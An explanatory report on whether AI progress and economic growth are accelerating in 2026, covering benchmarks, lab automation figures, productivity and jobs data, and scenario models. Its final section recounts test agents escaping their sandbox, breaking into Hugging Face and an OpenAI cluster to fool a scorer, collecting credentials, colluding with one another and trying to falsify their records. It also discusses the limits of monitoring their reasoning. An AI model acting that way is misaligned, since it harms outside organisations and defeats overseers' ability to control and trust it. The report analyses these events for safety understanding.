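Even people who know the tests well can be surprised by the results. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee explains that the trend up to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The employee already thought their own software engineering forecasts, made only a month earlier, were much too conservative.

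### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures progress with a broader index, which puts scores from many tests on a single scale. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

Since then, the pace has been roughly steady. Epoch put it at about 15 points a year using data up to December 2025, and at 14 in a September 2026 update. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the index rose about 16 points a year. It has risen faster since 2024 than before, but there is no clear sign that it has sped up again.

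A point on the index is easier to interpret when translated into computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate from Epoch's data that training a model with ten times as much computation raises its score by about 15 points. A steady gain of 15 points a year is therefore like multiplying training computation by ten every year, which is exponential growth.

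### Which growth curve?

An exponential that became steeper around 2024 fits both series reasonably well. The steady pace of Epoch's index is some evidence against a hyperbola, because growth on a hyperbola should keep speeding up. But two years is too short to rule out a hyperbola or an S-curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks a levelling-off is unlikely because none is visible yet. That is weak evidence, since a levelling-off would not be visible yet if the limit were still far away.

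The curve also depends on what people choose to measure. Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its 50% horizon is then about 17 hours, since 0.96^17 ≈ 0.5. If engineers reduce the chance of a mistake by one percentage point a year, the horizon grows to 23 hours, then 34, then 69, and in the fourth year it becomes infinite. A plot of the horizon would look something like a singularity, even though the error rate fell by the same modest amount every year.

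The time it takes to produce each new model may be more informative. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time between models shrinks towards zero. If each model takes at least three months to build, growth stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are.

### What caused the speed-up of 2024?

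AI is unlikely to have caused the speed-up in 2024, because it was not yet much help to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that even in February 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. An influential trial by Joel Becker and colleagues that year found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

A change in training methods is a better explanation. Around 2024, companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training rewards the ones that work. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that METR's trend will slow again once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. A company can increase a small budget tenfold in a few months, but it can't keep doing that once the budget is large.

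Companies were also buying far more chips. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022.

Since early 2025 AI has become much more useful to researchers, yet Epoch's index has kept rising at about the same pace. Believers in a rupture have two reasonable replies. Better research takes months to show up in a finished model, so the effect may not be visible yet. Progress might also have slowed without AI, because ideas were getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found in other industries. In that case AI would be helping to maintain the pace of progress but not causing an explosion.

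### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company sorts its research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

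Claude led less than 1 percent of this work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. By August, the company's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, which it admits is a weakness. A model could easily rate its own work too highly, or miss a conversation in which someone corrected it. The cut-off between levels can also exaggerate the rise. If Claude was just short of leading many tasks in February, a small improvement would have moved all of them into the higher category. Outside evaluators could check the ratings by judging a random sample of the work.

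In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the index the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work AI does, and a large share can produce a modest gain in speed. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time people would need to do the work. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time at all, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If people also did the AL3 work one and a half times as fast, research would go 1.9 times as fast overall.

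This is consistent with what Anthropic found when it looked at speed directly. In September it reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. One reason is that people still have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

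OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on AI very quickly. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced in Willison (2026). The company said in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. However, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

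The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as having stayed flat. This objection is useful because real research often lacks the clear questions and automatic marking of standard tests. But if the tasks are very hard, flat scores could hide a lot of progress, since a model might get much further with a problem and still fail to solve it.

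METR has tested AI's contribution more directly, using a contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further gain of 1 percent takes a person 16 hours and costs $2,500. By that estimate, $10,000 spent on human work would produce a gain of about 4 percent. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an entry from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

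*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches very quickly but still be unable to reach the high ones. After 82 improvements, most of the easy improvements in the contest had probably been made. A company with a lot of untidy new code would have more easy work left, so AI may help more there than in METR's test.

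### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI helps its own development enough to keep speeding it up. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress gets faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stay the same. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the same feedback, but they define it in terms of things companies could measure.

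They multiply three quantities:

1. How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort.
2. How much more effective research effort becomes when AI improves.
3. How much AI improves when algorithms do.

If the product is greater than 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Otherwise the effect dies away unless companies keep adding people or chips.

They set the value for research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of ability. They use Epoch's index to set the effect of algorithms on AI at about 6.5. The remaining quantity must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

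They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is roughly 1.09^16. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4 percent per point. Even if engineers' gains are real, research speeds up by less, because it also depends on computation for experiments.

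The threshold is at least as uncertain. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year comes from a 2024 study, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

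Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating AI's contribution from what companies spend on running AI for research. By their formula, that spending would have to make up at least half of all research spending, and perhaps all of it, to reach the threshold. Companies don't publish the figure. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computation went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product, so the share was probably far below half then.

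AI is probably helping to speed up its own progress, and helping more over time, but not yet enough to sustain an acceleration. This is not a safe margin, because the average since February 2025 is a poor guide to what the next point on the index will add, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger.

### The warning about an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Alan Chan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others, warned governments that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their paper. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced models, and AI could add the equivalent of millions more.

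Their evidence of automation includes Anthropic's figure of 26 percent and OpenAI's claim about tasks that take days. This shows that AI is doing more of the work, but not that progress is speeding up. The summary says that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper is more cautious and says that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could all slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

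For a rough sense of how much hardware matters, suppose a company gets a thousand times as many researchers, all of them AI, but no more chips for experiments. If labour counts for a third of research effort, its share in one estimate of training costs, a standard economic formula gives 1,000^(1/3), or ten times the effort. At first, a year of progress could then take about five weeks. But if every new idea needs its own large experiment, the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

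So the warning about years of progress in months is plausible even if the feedback never sustains itself. A company could get one enormous burst of progress from automation that fades as the easy improvements run out. If a government had only five weeks to respond, it might not matter much whether the burst would later fade.

A burst of progress might also be limited to certain skills. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common assumption that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after AI takes over AI research. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect an acceleration to come first in work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then get much better at making AI more efficient without getting much better at running a hospital.

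Experts were already divided before these figures appeared. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some saw AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Self-improvement or heavy spending?

Heavy spending could explain most of the recent progress. The computation used to train leading models has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this growth alone would add about ten points a year to Epoch's index. The other four to six points would require algorithmic efficiency to multiply by about 1.9 to 2.6 each year. That is slightly less than the threefold yearly growth researchers had estimated by 2024, before coding agents were very useful, so the recent progress can be explained without assuming that AI has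 sped up its own development.

This calculation is only a first check, because companies have published very little about training computation since 2024. It may also be wrong to separate better algorithms from more computation, since some algorithms show their full benefit only in very large models. Progress that seems to come from research might therefore stop if companies stopped buying chips. The revenue and investment that AI attracts also partly pay for those chips. That is a kind of feedback too, but it can't go faster than people can build chip factories and power stations.

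The most useful measurement would compare growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in companies' total research inputs, which are people, computation for experiments, and computation for running AI agents. If efficiency goes from tripling each year to increasing sixfold each year while inputs keep tripling, AI's own work is probably making research more productive. If growth in inputs speeds up just as much, spending is enough to explain the change. Companies could publish these growth rates without revealing how their models work.

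An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly assign its researchers to two groups of equal size, with the same chips and the same budget for agents. One group would use the newest model, and the other a model from a year earlier, about 15 points lower on Epoch's index. At the threshold of 15 percent a point, the group with the newer model would have to achieve as much as a group with eight times its people and computation. If it achieved only slightly more than the other group, self-improvement could not explain much of the year's progress.

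## Has faster AI changed output, growth and jobs?

AI could transform its own development and still barely affect a country's economic statistics. Optimists expect those statistics to show abundance, many alarmists expect job losses, believers in a rupture expect explosive growth, and gradualists expect slow adoption. So far the American figures fit the gradualists' prediction best, because output is still growing at about its usual rate. But software developers are producing much more code, and young people are faring worse in the jobs most exposed to AI.

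Kurzweil has admitted that weak productivity growth is a problem for him. In his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited*, he calls it "one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade".

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize, worked out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) how an approaching singularity would show up in national accounts. He defined the singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

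He argued that cheaper computing doesn't automatically speed up the whole economy, because software can't replace food or the materials and workers that factories need. The effect depends on how easily people can substitute information for other things, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend a larger share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and the fastest-improving part of the economy increasingly determines overall growth. If it is below 1, they spend a smaller share, and the slower-improving parts limit growth.

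A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of all tasks *a* times as productive, and workers move to wherever they are most needed. With an elasticity of *σ*, output is multiplied by

((1 − *s*) + *s* × *a*^(*σ*−1))^(1/(*σ*−1)).

The table shows the result when AI improves 30 percent of tasks.

| Productivity on AI's tasks | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1.25 |
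|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 million times | 2.0 times | about 10,800 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never grows to much more than double its original level, however good AI becomes, because people still have to do the other 70 percent of the work. Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* reports that Nordhaus used an elasticity of 1.25 between labour and information capital in his simulation.

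Nordhaus then listed seven signs to look for. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows some of them every month.

| If a singularity is approaching | Nordhaus's result, 2015 | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend more of their money on industries with fast productivity growth | No | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
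| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | No | Not tracked |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Computers, software and other information capital make up more of all capital | Yes, but over a century away | Two measures mild, one strong |
| Wages rise faster | No | Not tracked |

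In Nordhaus's model, faster wage growth would be a sign of a takeover by machines, because wages keep up with output per hour as long as people aren't too easy to replace. But American wage growth slowed from 2 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent between 2000 and 2013. Hanson reports that the data contradicted four of the six tests in the journal version, Nordhaus (2021).

The Stanford lab rates 12 indicators, including several that Nordhaus didn't use. In July 2026 it found strong evidence of a transformation in two, mild evidence in four and no evidence either way in six, and concluded that none of it was decisive. The two strong results were for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' assets. Both were rising long before ChatGPT, and because the lab compares today's figures with those of 2010, an old trend can count as strong evidence just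 by continuing.

Real interest rates (rates after inflation) may be more informative because they reflect what people expect. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years has little reason to save now, so lenders would demand high rates if they expected explosive growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated this indicator neutral in an earlier edition and mild in July. But rates were still not clearly outside their historical range, and heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

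A singularity might also occur without meeting all of Nordhaus's tests. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes an economy in which machines and workers are hard to substitute for each other at any given moment. Machines produce data, which makes machines more productive, and growth still becomes infinite at a finite date. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, while the Stanford lab thinks the ratio of capital to output could fall because each machine would produce much more.

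### Productivity growth and Acemoglu's forecast

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has been growing faster. It rose 2.9 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, a note from the fund manager GSFM. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the most optimistic interpretation, from Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs a Stanford lab. He estimated that productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025, to about 2.7 percent. He thinks productivity follows a J-curve, in which companies look less productive while they spend time and money reorganising, and later "harvest" the benefits.

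His own lab's tracker found no break in labour productivity growth five months later. The rise in productivity also has a simpler explanation. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that output has grown at about the same pace as in 2013 to 2019, while growth in labour has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Companies that kept too many staff after a downturn can produce this pattern just by cutting hours. Growth in capital also slowed, even though replacing workers with machines should have raised it.

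Building data centres also raises measured productivity, because it adds a lot to output and employs few people. This effect comes from spending on AI and would occur even if nobody found a use for the data centres.

Daron Acemoglu's forecast is a useful benchmark because he showed his arithmetic. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That is 4.6 percent of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on them at about 14 percent, which gives

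0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066.

AI would therefore raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over the whole decade. He thought the real figure would be lower, because later tasks would be harder to automate.

A gain of less than 0.07 percent a year is far too small to find in national statistics, so they can't confirm the forecast, though they could easily refute it if AI's effect turned out to be large. If AI caused even a tenth of the recent rise in productivity growth, its effect would be about 0.14 points a year, already twice the forecast.

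Acemoglu's assumption about adoption is easier to check, but the estimates conflict. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used generative AI in 5.7 percent of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. If the share of hours is close to the share of tasks, use had passed Acemoglu's ten-year figure in about one year. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume that AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. That is less than a third of Acemoglu's figure.

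Optimists sometimes reply that the statistics miss the benefits of free digital services. Nordhaus considered this and dismissed it too quickly. He estimated that consumers' purchases of information technology make up about 2.5 percent of output. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in those products by 10 points a year, he wrote, they would miss only 0.025 points of growth in the whole economy. But 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25, ten times his figure. An error of 0.25 points is still too small to hide a rupture, but it is almost four times the annual gain that Acemoglu expected from AI.

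### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

AI should raise productivity in programming if it does so anywhere, because programmers adopted it early and it works well for them. In a study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026), the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared program, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. This is a large increase, but developers could also double the count by splitting each change in two, without doing more work.

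Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

The two percentages fit together if coding is a modest part of the job. Developers also have to decide what to build, review one another's work and test it. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, which is a rise of 180 percent. If nothing else changes, the number of releases is multiplied by

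1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.30.

Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56 percent. To raise them further, companies would have to speed up reviews and testing, and AI may help with those too.

The lack of extra downloads suggests that demand for apps is limited. People have only so many hours for using apps, so a new budgeting app mostly takes users from an old one. Economic output depends on what people buy, so a developer can write three times as much code without increasing output. Some of the benefit may come later or from software that isn't counted in downloads, such as a program that a company writes for its own warehouse.

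The results support the gradualists' view of adoption but don't show that AI is weak. Becker and colleagues found that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down a year earlier.

### How many companies use AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they used it to produce goods or services. By late 2025, the Bureau was asking about use in any part of the business, and 18 percent said yes. Some of that increase came from the broader question, so the later trend is a better guide. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share saying yes to the broader question had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months.

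At that rate, half of American companies would be using AI around 2031. That would be quick compared with the adoption of electric motors, but slow for anyone who expects the economy to change beyond recognition by 2030. The 18 percent average for late 2025 counts all companies equally, whatever their size. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census figure of 32 percent for the same period, which weights companies by their number of employees.

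The share of companies that report using AI overstates how much work has changed, because it counts a company that uses AI for almost everything the same as one that uses it for a single newsletter. The Economist cites an estimate that only about 13 percent of working-age adults use generative AI every day, and most of them use it for separate small tasks.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment for some workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI can do, and compare people of different ages within them. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found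 no widespread displacement among workers as a whole.

AI is a plausible cause, because chatbots know what graduates learn from textbooks but lack the practical knowledge of older colleagues. There are several other possible causes:

- Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which hit technology companies hard.
- Many of those companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.
- A tax change that took effect in 2022 made it more expensive to employ software developers in the United States.

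All three fit the timing at least as well as AI does, because advertisements for programming jobs were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer part of this by comparing workers inside the same company, so a shock that hits all of a company's staff equally can't explain the gap. They also found the decline outside technology companies, and mainly in jobs where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. But the comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a company short of money stops hiring juniors first, whether or not it uses AI.

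Later evidence makes overhiring a weaker explanation for job cuts in information and communication technology. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), blames overhiring for the early cuts. But employment in the sector kept falling in the third quarter of 2025 while output rose, which he takes as a sign that AI was contributing.

In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects of more than about 1 percent. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents were very useful, and an average can hide losses among the youngest workers.

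Both findings could be correct. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of all jobs, and a third of those jobs are highly exposed, a 19 percent gap amounts to about half a percent of total employment. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in national figures, although it would matter a great deal to a 23-year-old with a new computer science degree. The mass unemployment that alarmists predict has not happened so far, but AI has probably made it harder for some people to start a career.

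### A $44 trillion economy by 2030?

Clark told the IMF in October that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable gives current output as $30.77 trillion, so this would be a rise of 43 percent, or about 9.4 percent a year for four years. According to Report, he conceded that the figure "sounds very outlandish".

The figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, who attach no probability to any of them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives all amounts at 2025 prices, so the rise excludes inflation. The period runs from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, which makes the growth slightly faster, at 40 percent in three and a half years.

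| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI in 2030 (1.4% in mid-2026) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output in 2030 | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income (60% now) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

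In the extreme scenario, people and companies would have to use AI for about 21 times as many tasks as in 2026. AI would do 90 percent of that work by itself, and no new office tasks would appear for people to do instead. Anthropic says this would probably require AI that improves itself.

The scenario combines the abundance optimists expect with the job losses many alarmists fear. Office workers, including managers, professionals and sales staff, would earn 11.5 percent less than without AI, and almost 18 percent of them would be unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as construction and care work, would be 34 percent higher. Total income from work would hardly change, so nearly all the extra output would go to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could make up for the office workers' losses with payments of about 9 percent of output, roughly the cost of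 Social Security and Medicare combined. They add that no country has ever responded to a new technology on that scale.

Clark connected the $44 trillion with new inventions and industries, but in the model almost all the growth comes from machines doing existing office work. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger in 2030, because laboratories still depend on physical work. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways AI could speed up its own progress. For the same reason, the model can't produce a singularity under any assumptions. Accepting the model doesn't require accepting Clark's argument about science, but anyone who does accept that argument should expect more growth than the model shows.

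The result also depends on how quickly companies can build data centres and other equipment. If capital responds much less to demand than the model assumes, output in 2030 is about $40.7 trillion, which is 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent, and the average wage falls by 9 percent. The model also leaves out lost demand. As Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, people who lose their jobs spend less, which could shrink the market for everything AI produces. The model also ignores advances in robots, which could push growth higher.

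Anthropic reports that the outside economists who read a draft disagreed. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understated what was already visible. Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all, and more than one thought the model underestimated AI's effect on technological progress. Clark was more cautious in an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, where he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent a year and rejected forecasts of 20 to 30 percent.

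The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* update of January 2026 estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, much less than the 13 or so points that the extreme scenario adds to American growth in its final year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reports that, according to an IMF staff note from April, the gains depend on adoption, energy, data centres and institutions. In October the IMF also warned that borrowed money could magnify losses if AI investments disappoint.

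Technology companies are betting on a boom anyway. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest in the US spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice that in 2026. They argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and estimate that the planned investment implies a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending shows how much the companies expect to gain, but investors have been wrong on a similar scale before, including about railways and the early internet.

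Slow growth in 2026 doesn't rule out the extreme scenario, because nearly all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. AI use should diverge sooner. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach and its use both follow S-curves, which imply that people will use AI for about 1.9 percent of tasks by mid-2027 in the modest scenario and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. A survey of working hours could detect a gap that size well before it appeared in national output. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast AI was improving and spreading.

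## What the incidents and safety research of 2026 say about danger

Slow economic growth does not protect against dangerous AI, because a system can break into a company's computers without first changing the economy. Optimists think people can contain such dangers as AI becomes more capable, while alarmists think containment will eventually fail. Until 2026 both sides relied mostly on analogies and laboratory experiments, but that year AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real organisations during tests.

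### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It gave each agent a program with a known flaw and told it to obtain a hidden code using only that flaw. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from the internet and each other. It turned off most of the safeguards used in its public products to see what the models could do.

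Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Agents that were stuck found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and then found a way onto the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that about 95 percent of those ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended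 to release.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the hidden codes, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the codes.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board at the time joined in. A few refused. One agent hesitated to harm a real company until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation.

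### Bad security, obedience or something worse?

Riemer and Peter, researchers who deny that the singularity has begun, blame OpenAI's management for the attack. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they call it a "gross failure of security governance". They argue that the models have no goals except the ones people give them, and that talk of rogue agents shifts blame from the engineers to the technology.

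The record supports them on security. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. In early July, its security staff rebuilt the software store after an outage. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed something wrong only on 19 July, by which time the agents had also gained full control of one of its own research clusters.

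Security specialists found most of this familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends old remedies, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code, and describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Common Dreams that very few people understand the limits of sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test agents.

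Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Whoever is at fault for the security, the public still needs to know how dangerous the agents are. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, interprets the breakout as obedience rather than rebellion, because the agents were trying to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, had a similar impression, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI had also told the agents which flaw to use, and they ignored that limit to get a passing score. Like an employee who forges accounts to meet a sales target, they were neither rebelling nor obeying.

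Commentators also disagreed about how to describe the agents. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, recounts that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described them as a series of secret "civilizations" and that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called his account "dangerously misleading". Seth's warning is fair. Saying that an agent believed something is shorthand for what it wrote and then acted on, and does not imply that the agent has an inner life.

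### What the attack adds to the case for catastrophe

Of the alarmists' four premises, the attack most strongly supports the claim that training doesn't reliably instil the goals developers intend. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. The agents had learned to pursue the score rather than the task, much as Langosco's game-playing AI had learned to run to the right rather than reach the coin.

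The same findings give optimists some hope, because people may be able to fix a fault they can trace to training. OpenAI also reports that attacks on infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer when it ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot. But companies run a great many agents. If the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, for example, 30,000 runs would still produce about three attacks.

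The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents seek resources and resist shutdown. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group, as Bostrom predicted. But others volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, which a system that valued its own survival above all would have refused to do. Bostrom could answer that survival matters to such a system only as a means to its goal, and that these agents expected the group to carry on. The agents were stuck on hacking tasks, where stolen access is unusually useful, so they are a poor sample of AI systems in general.

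The attack provides little evidence for or against the premise that people couldn't correct a superintelligence, because none of these agents was one. Most of them stopped running at about the same time, in the early hours of 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion until a week later, so it is hard to credit anyone's oversight with stopping them.

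The agents' written reasoning is more encouraging. At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 percent managed it in small trials. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI has software that checks such reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little optimistic, since OpenAI was testing the software on an attack it already understood. This kind of monitoring also works only while models keep writing down what they are about to do.

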